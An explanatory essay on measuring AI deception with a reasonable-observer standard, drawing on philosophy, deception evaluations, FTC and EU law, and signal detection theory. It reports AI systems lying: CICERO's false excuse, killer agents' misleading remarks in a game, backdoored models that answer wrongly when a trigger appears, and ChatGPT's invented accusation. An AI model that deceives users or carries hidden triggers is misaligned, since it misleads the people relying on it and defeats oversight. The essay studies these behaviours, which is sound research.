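# The reasonable-observer standard in evaluations of AI deception

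## Deceptive, misleading and believable outputs

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video. Language models such as ChatGPT answer questions and hold conversations, while other systems make photographs of people who do not exist or recordings of words that nobody spoke. Some of this material leads people to believe false things, so developers, regulators and independent researchers run structured tests, called evaluations, of what a system produces and how it affects people. Many evaluations report a rate of "deception".

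In ordinary speech, a deceiver knows the truth and wants someone else to miss it. This meaning is hard to apply to AI systems because philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Much of the law of deception avoids a similar difficulty with people and companies by testing whether the words would probably mislead a reasonable member of the audience, whatever the speaker believed or intended. Evaluators could use the same test, with a panel of human judges providing the evidence, but they would first have to decide what the panel is measuring.

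### Three properties of an output

An output is deceptive when the system that produced it aimed to mislead. It is misleading when it tends to give the people who encounter it a false belief. It is believable when observers, under stated conditions, take it for what it purports to be or accept its claim as true. These properties often occur together, so evaluators can easily measure one and report another.

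Examples from philosophical writing on lying show how deceptive, misleading and believable statements differ. Suppose an official announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, believes it, and is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) uses nearly this case to show that a sincere false statement is not a lie. If the whole country believes the official, the announcement is misleading and highly believable, but nobody has deceived anyone on purpose. The opposite happens when Sophie tells Nicole, untruthfully, that she got no homework today, and Nicole does not believe her. Sophie has still lied, although Nicole holds no false belief as a result.

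A true statement can also mislead. John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before, and her answer misleads John by omitting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a palter.

Believability is not a fault in itself, because accurate answers should be believable too. Viewers who dismiss a genuine recording as fake form a false belief even though nothing in the recording was false. A panel that rejected everything would never accept a fake, but it would be wrong about all the authentic material.

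### Three questions for a judge

A researcher who shows a judge an output has to ask a specific question about it. The question may call for an origin judgement (who or what made the output, or whether a recording is authentic), a content judgement (whether what the output says is true) or an intent judgement (whether the speaker is trying to deceive the listener).

CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the alliance-making board game Diplomacy, went offline for ten minutes during a game. When a human player asked where it had been, CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) call this a bald-faced lie that may have strengthened the player's impression of dealing with a person. A judge could assess this one message on three questions: whether a human wrote it, whether the phone call took place, and whether the writer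 meant to mislead.

Knowing where an output came from often does not settle whether its content is true, so a judge can be right about one and wrong about the other. Someone who believes a chatbot's correct summary of a bus timetable, but thinks a person wrote it, has the origin wrong and the content right. With an authentic photograph of a flood and a caption that gives the wrong year, a judge may get the origin right and the content wrong. So a study finding that people cannot tell AI-written news from human-written news does not show whether they believe the news. Similarly, success at spotting false claims does not show that the same judges could spot a synthetic voice.

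How closely the questions of origin and content are tied depends on the kind of output. *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025), an essay on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), classes both fake scientific papers with fictitious references and deepfakes (fabricated pictures, videos or audio) as misleading content, separate from false beliefs about the system itself, such as taking it for a friend. Yet a panel would encounter fake papers and deepfakes quite differently. Someone who takes a cloned voice for a real one will usually also believe that the person spoke those words, so the mistake about origin leads to one about content. A chatbot user generally knows that a machine is answering, but a fictitious reference can still mislead them.

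### Measuring from the sender's side

Sender-side measures compare an output with the model's own reasoning or reported beliefs. They follow from definitions that treat deception as an attempt. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, a 2025 paper on deception under ordinary prompts, defines it as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. The psychological definition it adapts also includes attempts "whether successful or not". Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for such behaviour, likewise defines strategic deception as attempting to systematically cause a false belief in order to accomplish some outcome. Sophie's lie fully counts as deception under these definitions.

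*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) turns this idea into a detailed scoring rubric for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A second language model, the judge, receives the question, a reference answer, the written reasoning and the final answer. To flag a response as deceptive, the judge must identify who would be misled, what materially false belief the response would create or preserve, and what evidence points to deliberate misleading rather than an ordinary mistake. It must also rule out ten innocent explanations, including confusion, openly harmful advice, obvious fiction, and a deceptive plan that the tested model considered but dropped. The judge does not flag a response when in doubt.

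Under this rubric, a wrong answer is not deceptive merely because it is wrong, so the sincere official does not count as deceptive. Mary does, because the rubric includes true statements that the speaker deliberately selects to create a false impression. The labels matched people's judgements fairly well. When the judge model flagged a response, the majority of human annotators agreed 94% of the time, excluding items they had marked unclear. Other judge models given the same rubric agreed less closely with the first judge model.

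Asad and colleagues also asked each model how likely its own answer was to be correct. On one set of scenarios with conflicting pressures but no instruction to say anything false, Qwen3-32B gave an average probability of 0.35 for the responses that the judge model flagged and 0.81 for the rest. Low reported belief was therefore a useful warning sign, but it failed on models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name, appeared in the user's message. Two of these models rated their false answers as about 84% and 87% likely to be true. They were sincere by their own reports, but a user who trusted them would have been just as misled as by a deliberate lie.

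In a small part of the study, student annotators also compared pairs of flagged answers to the same prompt. In 78% of comparisons, they said they would be more likely to follow the answer that the model had reported being more ready to defend. This is evidence about which of two deceptive answers is more persuasive, but it doesn't measure how many readers would have followed either one.

### Measuring from the audience's side

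Receiver-side measures start from what the audience comes to believe. The best-known definition of this kind, from Park and colleagues, describes deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. An AI system can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals, as long as its behaviour regularly produces false beliefs and makes sense as a way of promoting another outcome, such as winning a game or pleasing a user.

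An instructive case comes from a text-based murder game. AI agents playing the killer often made remarks such as "It's so sad to see that Billy has died." The remark is not false, and it is hard to call deceptive on its own. But such remarks made players who had not witnessed the murder less likely to identify the killer. The evidence of deception is this effect over many games, which can't be seen by examining the sentence.

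The second half of Park and colleagues' definition, the outcome other than truth, concerns the system rather than the audience. On that basis, they exclude simple confabulation and deepfakes, in which they see no AI systematically manipulating anyone. They do include imitation, as when a language model repeats the common misconception that cracking one's knuckles may cause arthritis. Under the rubric in *Confidently Deceptive*, that answer would count as an ordinary error unless something in the reasoning showed an attempt to mislead, even though Asad and colleagues cite Park's definition as the basis of their own. Two evaluations that share a definition can therefore classify the same sentence differently, because one looks for a pattern of false beliefs and the other for signs of deliberateness.

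Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception without reference to the sender. A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move its addressee's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think. In the terms set out above, this is a definition of misleading. Suppose she thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true and would settle on 60% under those conditions. A statement that lowers her estimate to 20% misleads her, and so does one that raises it to 95%, because her estimate is then 35 points from 60% instead of 30.

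The definition deliberately compares her beliefs with her own considered view. If the standard were the truth as developers or regulators see it, a system could hide evidence about vaccine side effects to promote the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, and this would not count as deceptive. To apply the definition, however, an evaluator would have to record what many people believe before exposure to the system, after exposure, and after something close to full inquiry, over a wide range of questions. Tarsney estimated that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model and judged it unrealistic at scale.

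It takes less work to fix the facts in advance. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) staged conversations such as a seller describing a house to a buyer, and measured how far the buyer's beliefs were from the true features of the house, a distance they call belief misalignment. An older measure adds up how much the listener's beliefs change, whether or not they become more accurate. Suppose a buyer gives even odds that a house has a garage, when it has none. A seller who moves the buyer to 90% and a seller who moves the buyer to 10% have both caused a change of 40 points, but only the first has misled the buyer. Belief misalignment rises in the first case and falls in the second. It also tracked human judgements of deception more closely than the existing measures the team tested. However, the buyer was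 itself a language model with no instruction to suspect the seller, so even though the measure agreed with people about which dialogues were deceptive, this does not establish that people would have believed the seller.

Leaving the sender out also raises a principled objection. Berger (2026) argues in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that behavioural definitions include simple and relatively harmless cases and miss what distinguishes strategic deception, in which a system represents the truth and acts so that someone else will not learn it. This is a serious defect for anyone worried about a model that hides its aims from its developers, and a panel's answers cannot fix it. For other purposes, Tarsney fairly replies that a system able to talk consumers into buying a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

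### Why a threshold is needed

Taken literally, a definition of deception based only on the receiver's beliefs covers almost every output. Any answer of reasonable length changes many beliefs, and some of those changes will make somebody's beliefs less accurate. For example, a reader who learns that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius may then expect it to boil at that temperature on a mountaintop. Restricting the definition to systems that mislead knowingly does not help much, since a sufficiently capable model could predict some of these side effects and would then count as deceptive every time it answered. If the definition instead required people to be wrong about everything afterwards, no output would qualify.

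In daily life, people usually judge whether someone is being deceptive by their motive. Suppose two teachers each give a student the same simplified and partly wrong model, one as a step towards a better model and the other to manipulate the student. The students' beliefs may change in exactly the same way, but most people would call only the second teacher deceptive. Judging AI systems by motive, however, brings back the dispute about machine intentions. It also excuses systems that mislead through something like negligence or that report believing their own false answers.

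The definitions already contain partial thresholds. Park and colleagues require a systematic pattern. Tarsney ties each verdict to a stated question, which excludes unrelated side effects but requires someone to choose the question. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) set the most explicit threshold in *ASSERT*, which describes a method for auditing AI systems developed at Microsoft. They ignore intent, arguing that a transcript alone does not reveal it, and compare what the system conveyed with a supplied set of facts. A misrepresentation counts only if it is material, meaning that correcting it would plausibly and non-trivially change the user's understanding, reliance or decision in the task at hand. For example, it would be material to tell someone that a plan is approved when approval depends on a safety review.

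Materiality narrows the range of cases, but it depends on a user whom nobody has described. An engineer might ask about the safety review unprompted, while a hurried manager would not. In the audit, a judge model decides what would matter to the user, and three judge models that scored the same 120 conversations passed between 80% and 95% of them. Evaluators still have to specify whose reaction counts, how much care to expect of that person, and how large the misled share (the proportion of a panel that ends up with the false belief) must be. The law has long used the reasonable observer to settle such questions. This is a hypothetical member of the audience, acting with ordinary care, whose reaction decides whether something counts as misleading. Can this standard supply the missing threshold for AI outputs, and can a real panel's answers substitute for the hypothetical observer's reaction?

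## The reasonable observer in law

Lawyers use the "reasonable person" as a standard for both conduct and interpretation. To decide whether a driver or surgeon was negligent, a court compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. To decide whether an advertisement or promise was misleading, a court considers how a reasonable person in its audience would have understood it. The speaker's diligence does not settle that question, so a company can review its wording for months and still publish a misleading advertisement.

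*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) proposes reasonable behaviour as an explicit goal for AI research and applies the standard mainly to the actor. On this view, people should be able to expect from a model at least what they expect from a reasonable person doing the same work, and its mistakes should be ones they can understand and work around. Rane cites *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land, heard repeatedly from his neighbour that it was a fire hazard, and said he would chance it. Judges in an evaluation built on this standard would assess conduct, such as whether a coding agent took sensible precautions before deleting files, and would not need to be asked what they themselves had come to believe.

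Rane's discussion of contracts, however, concerns the audience. In *Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods Co.* (1907), an employee told the company's president that he would leave unless he had a contract for the next year. The president told him to go ahead, get his men out and not worry about it. The company later dismissed him, and the president said he had only meant that they would return to the subject. The court held the company to a renewed contract because a reasonable person could have taken the president's words as agreement. The same test protects speakers from far-fetched readings. A plaintiff sued Pepsi for a Harrier jet because a television commercial had jokingly offered one for reward points. He lost because no reasonable viewer would have taken the offer seriously.

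Rane expected courts to treat AI in the same way, since it is unclear what "intent" would mean for a system made of numerical weights. A Canadian tribunal had already done so in 2024, when it held an airline liable for information its chatbot had made up. The second figure, who hears or reads the words and reacts to them, is the reasonable observer that evaluators could borrow.

### The FTC's test for deception

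The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces a statute that forbids deceptive practices but does not define them. In a letter to Congress, now known as its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) drew a definition from decades of cases. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and the misleading point is material. Two commissioners dissented.

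"Likely to mislead" is a prediction about an audience, so the FTC does not have to find anyone who was misled. According to Preston and Richards (1986), in *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising*, a new majority of commissioners chose this wording to replace the older phrase "capacity or tendency" to deceive, which the commissioners considered circular.

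The test does not require intent, but evidence of intent helps the agency. If a seller meant an advertisement to convey a certain message, the agency presumes that reading the advertisement that way is reasonable and infers that the message mattered to buyers. An evaluation could use a model's written reasoning in the same way. Reasoning that revealed a plan to imply something false would support a finding that the answer did imply it, but innocent reasoning would not show how the audience would read the answer.

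The requirement that consumers act reasonably protects sellers from liability for outlandish misunderstandings. The FTC took its example from a 1963 decision. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker who sells it has not deceived them. For similar reasons, the agency generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously. But a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" could not excuse the phrase as sales talk, because it came with other grossly exaggerated claims and would have made them more convincing.

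The US Federal Trade Commission accepts that reasonable consumers may read only an advertisement's headline, so accurate text further down may not correct a false one. In a 1962 case about a supermarket's advertisements, it agreed with a finding that very few readers would read the fine print. It therefore considers an advertisement's overall impression. The label on Listerine mouthwash, for example, placed "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a mention of colds and sore throats. Together the two phrases conveyed that Listerine could prevent or cure colds, although neither did so alone.

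An evaluation departs from this test in both respects if it shows judges one sentence from a long chatbot answer and asks them to study it closely. The judges don't see the context that might create or correct a false impression, and they are asked to read more carefully than most users do.

A reasonable reading does not have to be the only one or the most common. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. In a footnote, the FTC added: "A material practice that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers is deceptive." It gave no percentage, although Preston and Richards cite an appeals court that accepted 15% or even 10%.

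The footnote is hard to apply to a panel because it refers to a minority *of reasonable consumers*, whereas a survey counts everyone who takes part. If 12% of a panel misreads an answer, they may be careful people whom an ambiguous sentence misled, or they may resemble the people who think Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The percentage alone doesn't show which, so someone has to examine the wording and the judges' explanations and decide whether the misreading was reasonable.

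### Targeted groups and material claims

When a seller aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC judges it from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. Its examples include children, the elderly and the terminally ill, who may be especially open to exaggerated promises of a cure. The standard can also be higher than usual, since the agency would judge a prescription-drug advertisement written for doctors in light of their training. These groups are only examples, and whether a special audience exists depends on the facts of each case. A homework chatbot sold to twelve-year-olds would call for a panel of twelve-year-olds, because graduate students' reactions would be weak evidence of whether it misleads children that age.

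A claim is material if it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product. The agency presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. Where no presumption applies, it may require evidence that consumers care, such as a reliable survey, credible testimony, or a higher price for a product with the advertised feature than for a similar one without it. The agency does not ask whether consumers have a good reason for their preferences, such as wanting one kind of wood rather than another.

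The *ASSERT* audit of conversations uses a very similar idea of materiality, but it relies on a judge model to determine what would have mattered to the user. Under the FTC's approach, what matters to consumers is a fact about them that an evaluator could measure. A researcher could correct the judges' false belief and then ask whether they would now choose differently.

### When the agency needs outside evidence

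The FTC takes the meaning of an express claim from its words. It can often work out the meaning of an implied claim from the document as a whole, as it did with the Listerine label. When it can't, it requires outside evidence that reasonable consumers draw the implication. This may be expert opinion, consumer testimony, a survey, a copy test (which measures what people take from an advertisement after seeing it) or any other reliable evidence of how consumers interpret the claim.

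The agency cannot always rely on its own reading of what consumers will believe, as a case about souvenirs shows. Its lawyers alleged that a company called Leonard Porter misled shoppers in Alaska by selling unmarked souvenirs, which the shoppers took for the handmade work of Alaska Natives. The commissioners dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown that shoppers made this assumption, and they would not infer it from looking at the goods. They required some evidence beyond the goods themselves, though it did not have to be elaborate.

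The Alaska shoppers' supposed mistake was about origin, and an unlabelled AI-generated photograph presents the same difficulty. An evaluator cannot tell from the image alone whether viewers assume that a camera took it, because that depends on where they see it and what they expect to find there. A panel can provide this evidence. Panels are most useful for implied claims and assumptions of this kind, and least useful for establishing what a plain statement means.

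The agency still weighs surveys alongside other evidence. The reasonable consumer is a legal construct, and the people deciding the case can reject a survey with a leading question or the wrong audience.

### The 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the agency applied this test to AI in a controversial way when it proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which concerns companies that market AI systems. The FTC (2026) announced the proposal after a 2-0 vote and said that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives. President Trump had ordered the agency to address state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs, and in its announcement the agency singled out Colorado's AI Act as one that appears to coerce companies into making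 such changes.

Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's analysis, reports the FTC's reasoning that companies have "explicitly and implicitly" promised the public the best outputs that technology reasonably allows, so consumers expect accuracy unless they hear otherwise. A company breaks this promise if it deliberately steers its system towards some other goal without disclosing it. The agency's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions. Motive makes no difference, so a company that was only trying to comply with state law could still be liable.

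The proposal does not cover ordinary errors. If a model invents a court case because of its technical limits, the agency does not regard the invention as deceptive in itself. The test is based on the audience, and a reader of the invented case may be just as wrong as a reader of a deliberately slanted answer, but the representation the agency is judging is the company's promise about its product, roughly "this system tries to be accurate". Such an error does not make that promise false. An evaluator who shows individual answers to a panel is testing a different representation, the answer itself, so the cause of a false statement is irrelevant.

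The proposal also allows for aims other than accuracy. According to a passage quoted in *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with brevity, clarity and relevance, and some users ask for fiction. A company can change what users expect by disclosing its priorities, but Steptoe reports that general or boilerplate disclaimers are unlikely to be enough.

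To support its view that people trust AI systems, the agency cited a statistic that consumers accept outputs without further fact-checking "over 90% of the time". PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), an article in a marketing trade publication, traces the citation to a Forbes column about research by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. That research is probably Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), a study of 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai during one week in January 2026. Language models checked each conversation for 11 user behaviours, including fact-checking. The Business Engineer's *The Competence Trap*, a commentary on Anthropic's data, reports that new users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations, which would leave about 91% without fact-checking.

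If this is the source, the agency's wording goes well beyond the data. The classifiers could detect only checks that appeared in the conversation. Anthropic warned that users might also compare an answer with what they already know, run the code, or show a draft to a colleague, none of which would have been counted. In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier exchanges to refine their work instead of accepting the first response. Refining an answer is not the same as checking whether it is true, but it is hard to call it simple acceptance. The sample also came from one service and probably had a higher share of early adopters than the general population.

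Other evidence suggests that people seldom check. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told the agency about research on the AI summaries that appear above search results, in which users clicked on the cited sources only 1% of the time (FDD, 2026). That figure does not measure how many users believed the summary. Finding the share of users that an answer misleads requires asking them what they believe after reading it.

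### Was the promise assumed or shown?

The most relevant objection to the proposal is that the agency called the expectation of accuracy "eminently reasonable" without citing a survey, a study of consumer understanding or any data on complaints. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on free expression and technology, raised this objection in a joint comment. They added that the companies' advertisements do not all make the same promise. The agency itself had quoted xAI presenting Grok as a "truth-seeking" companion and Anthropic presenting Claude as safe, accurate and secure. The groups argued that customers choose between products partly because of such differences.

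The 1983 statement partly answers the objection, because it lets the agency find an implied claim without a survey when the advertising itself makes the meaning clear. But the agency is now inferring a single implied promise from a whole industry's marketing, and assuming that users who ask for medical facts, cover letters and bedtime stories all expect the same thing. Its lawyers lost the Alaska souvenir case when they relied on a much simpler assumption. The objection is sound as long as the agency has no study of users' expectations, which would be easy to run.

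Supporters of the proposal also appeal to the reasonable consumer. CyberScoop reported that the America First Legal Foundation, a conservative non-profit, urged the agency to adopt the policy in full, relying on what a "reasonable consumer" would expect from the way companies advertise their models. When neither side has measured what consumers expect, each can claim that a reasonable consumer would expect whatever supports its case.

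Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also argue that deception law covers what companies claim about their products, not the content an expressive product produces. They cite the FTC's earlier AI cases, which concerned claims such as that a tool could accurately detect AI-written text or that a chatbot could replace a lawyer. They say a government standard for accurate output would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If they are right, the FTC's test does not govern a chatbot's individual answers. Researchers could still adopt the test's structure for evaluations, because a private test does not restrict anyone's speech.

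Comments on the FTC's proposed policy statement, published in the Federal Register, closed on 31 July 2026, and the statement was still a proposal at the end of August. Even a final version would only explain how the agency intends to apply existing law, and courts could disagree with it.

### Chatbots under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses a reasonable observer for a narrower purpose, to decide when providers must tell people that they are interacting with AI. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems to disclose this unless it is already obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The duty does not cover the accuracy of a system's answers, so a provider still meets it if its chatbot discloses that it is AI and then gives false answers.

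The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued in final form on 20 July, explain how a provider should define the reasonable observer. The provider first identifies the audience, including people outside the target market who could foreseeably use the system. It then considers how informed, observant and careful an average member of that audience would be in the actual setting. The provider must expect less of an audience likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities, and may expect more if only trained professionals can use the system.

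The exception applies only where "almost no doubt" remains for an average member of the audience, and the provider must show this. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough, because people may still fail to recognise one. A code-review assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a chatbot on an ordinary help desk does not, because users may think a person is replying. The European Commission says that providers cannot rely on the exception at all if vulnerable members of the public can use the system and would find it less obvious that they are dealing with AI. For most public chatbots, the users who are easiest to confuse therefore matter more than the average person.

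Researchers who build a talking system solely to study whether people can distinguish it from a human do not have to disclose that it is an AI under the Act, although research ethics rules still apply. This exclusion helps people who run panels, because disclosure would give away the answer to the experiment.

### Can a reasonable person have cognitive biases?

The European Commission took its concept of the average person from EU consumer law and wants regulators to interpret it consistently with that law. A consumer-law ruling by the EU's Court of Justice therefore also matters for AI. In *Compass Banca* (case C-646/22, decided in November 2024), an Italian bank offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies. The Italian competition authority fined the bank, partly because presenting the two products together could make customers think they had to buy the insurance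 to get the loan. An Italian court then asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer is a fully rational decision-maker or someone whose choices depend on how a seller frames the options.

The Court of Justice kept the established definition of a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect consumer, but added that cognitive biases may impair such a consumer's decisions. A general finding from psychology is not enough to condemn a sales practice. An authority must show that the practice was likely, in the circumstances of the case, to materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably careful consumer. The Court did not consider offering a loan and insurance together unfair in every case.

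An evaluator should therefore not discard panel judges merely because they fell for a confident tone or a misleading order of presentation, because careful people are open to such effects too. The evaluator does need to show that the output caused the mistake, for example by giving a comparable group the same facts in a neutral form. If both groups make the same mistake equally often, the framing probably did not cause it.

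### A different audience for deepfakes

Article 50 also requires those who use AI professionally to make deepfakes to disclose that the material is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake partly by its effect. It is an image, audio recording or video made or altered with AI that resembles existing people, places, events or other subjects and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic speech by an invented politician could count as a deepfake, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

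The words "authentic" and "truthful" correspond closely to judgements of origin and content. In the guidelines, authenticity concerns whether the material is what it purports to be in its source or making, and truthfulness concerns whether what it represents is factually correct. Material can meet this part of the definition by falsely appearing to be either one, even if the person who publishes it did not intend to mislead anyone.

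The European Commission tells publishers to judge whether a clip is a deepfake by considering the different groups in the audience they can reasonably foresee, and it expressly rejects an average-person standard. A clip may count if it falsely appears authentic to only one part of that audience. If children or people who know little about AI are likely to see a clip, it can be a deepfake because it would fool them, even if it would not fool most adults. But publishers do not have to consider every later viewer. A company that shows a clip only in its internal newsletter need not assume that the general public will see it.

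Context can also take realistic material outside the definition. An AI-generated prairie behind human actors in a film is not a deepfake, because cinema audiences do not expect the background to be real. A fully AI-generated actor probably is, because the actor is essential to what the audience thinks it is watching. Small edits such as colour correction usually have too little effect on whether viewers take the material as genuine to count as deepfakes. This resembles the FTC's materiality requirement, but the EU test concerns the effect on perception and does not require proof that viewers would have acted differently.

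A panel for deepfakes should therefore report results for each foreseeable group, because an overall average could hide the group whose mistake brings the clip under the rule. The Act's duty to label AI-written text, by contrast, covers publications that inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Neither condition depends on how the text appears to readers.

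### Forged images and a false accusation

The role of a reasonable observer depends heavily on the surrounding rule, as two American examples show. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images of people without their consent, including computer-generated ones. It calls these computer-generated images "digital forgeries" and covers them only if a reasonable person, viewing the image as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the individual.

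This is also a test of origin, but the wording is stricter than "likely to mislead". An image that fools one viewer in five may mislead a significant minority, but the other four have distinguished it from a photograph. Taken literally, "indistinguishable" suggests that even attentive viewers could do no better than guess. The definition does not specify how long the reasonable person looks, on what screen, or whether a visible "AI-generated" label makes the image distinguishable. The harm also does not depend only on realism, since a crude forgery can humiliate its victim even when every viewer knows it is fake.

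*Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a Georgia trial court in May 2025, concerned the content of ChatGPT's output. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was using ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely stated that the organisation had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. He sued OpenAI for defamation, and his claim depended partly on whether a reasonable reader would have understood the output as stating actual facts about him.

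The court held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have done so. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could give inaccurate information, and during the conversation ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not open the link he provided. He had seen it invent things before, and he had access to the real complaint. He established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

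The same judgment also considered whether OpenAI had acted as a reasonable person would. The court found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and Walters had not shown that he suffered any damage. OpenAI would have won on these grounds even if the accusation had been entirely believable. An evaluator who cites the case as proof that a warning prevents deception therefore claims too much. The ruling also concerned a single, unusually well-equipped reader, and it does not bind courts elsewhere.

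The disclaimers in *Walters* also gave users more warning than the fine print that the FTC considers inadequate, because some appeared in the conversation itself and concerned the document that Riehl wanted summarised. The customer in the Canadian airline case received no such warning when he asked the company's chatbot about its fares, and the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known to check the answer against another page of the same website. A panel can account for this difference only if its members see the warnings where real users would see them and have no more outside information than those users would have.

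### Audience, context and materiality without a number

An evaluator who follows these rules should draw the panel from the people the system will foreseeably reach and show them the output in its normal setting, with the usual labels and distractions. If the purpose is to find deception in the FTC's sense, the false belief should also be one that would affect a choice. A test that leaves out any of these conditions may still produce an interesting result, but it should not be called a reasonable-observer test.

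The rules do not set a fixed threshold for how many people must be fooled. In a hypothetical case, 100 people watch an unlabelled synthetic video advertisement in which a well-known doctor recommends a supplement. Twelve believe the doctor really made the recording, and ten of those twelve are over 75. The average viewer is not fooled, but under the EU guidelines the video may still be a deepfake if older people were a foreseeable part of its audience. Under the FTC's test, the result depends on whether the twelve made a reasonable mistake, whether the endorsement would affect what they buy, and whether 12% is a "significant" minority.

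Counting more people would make the 12% more precise, but it would not show whether 12% is too many. According to the recitals of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the average-consumer test is not a statistical test, and national courts and authorities must use their own judgement.

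## Separating a judge's skill from a judge's suspicion

When 12 of 100 viewers take a synthetic doctor for a real one, the other 88 did not necessarily see anything wrong with the video. Some may distrust every advertisement in which a doctor recommends a supplement, and would have rejected a genuine recording too. The misled share is 12% whether the 88 spotted the fake or were suspicious of all such advertisements. To separate skill from general suspicion, a researcher must show the panel both genuine and fake items, then count how many fakes it accepts and how many genuine items it rejects.

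Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, turns those counts into two measures. One is how well a judge tells the two kinds of item apart, and the other is how much evidence the judge wants before saying "fake". Most of the studies below concern judgements about origin, but the same arithmetic works for judgements about content. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work, counting the correction of an unsupported statement as a hit and a change to a true one as a false alarm.

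### Four kinds of answer

Suppose two judges each watch 100 fake videos and 100 genuine ones, one at a time, and label each one "fake" or "genuine".

| | Judge A: "fake" | Judge A: "genuine" | Judge B: "fake" | Judge B: "genuine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fakes | 80 hits | 20 misses | 60 hits | 40 misses |
| 100 genuine videos | 40 false alarms | 60 correct rejections | 20 false alarms | 80 correct rejections |

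Judge A has a hit rate (H) of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.40. Judge B has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. Each judge's two rates capture all the results in that judge's half of the table, because any fake that isn't a hit is a miss, and any genuine video that isn't a false alarm is a correct rejection.

Both judges give 140 right answers out of 200, or 70%, but A misses 20% of the fakes and B misses 40%. An evaluator might call a fake misleading if it fools more than 25% of a panel, an arbitrary threshold. The average fake would fool 20% of a panel of people like A and 40% of a panel of people like B, so the evaluator would call it misleading only with the second panel. The share of the panel that is misled is its miss rate on fakes, which doesn't count the 40 genuine videos that A wrongly called fake.

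### Evidence and a cut-off

The theory treats each look at an item as a noisy measurement. A fake video gives the judge some evidence of fakery, such as a smeared hairline or lips slightly out of step with the voice. Genuine videos also give some, because of poor lighting or heavy compression. The judge's impressions fall along a line from "looks entirely genuine" on the left to "looks entirely fake" on the right. Impressions of genuine videos form a bell curve on this line, and impressions of fakes form another curve further right that overlaps the first.

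The judge chooses a cut-off on this line and calls everything to the right of it fake. The hit rate is the share of the area under the fake curve that is to the right of the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the corresponding share for the genuine curve. A more suspicious judge moves the cut-off to the left, which catches more fakes and mislabels more genuine videos but doesn't change the distance between the curves.

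If both curves are normal and equally wide, H and F are enough to reconstruct the whole picture. The inverse normal function, z, converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves:

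c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

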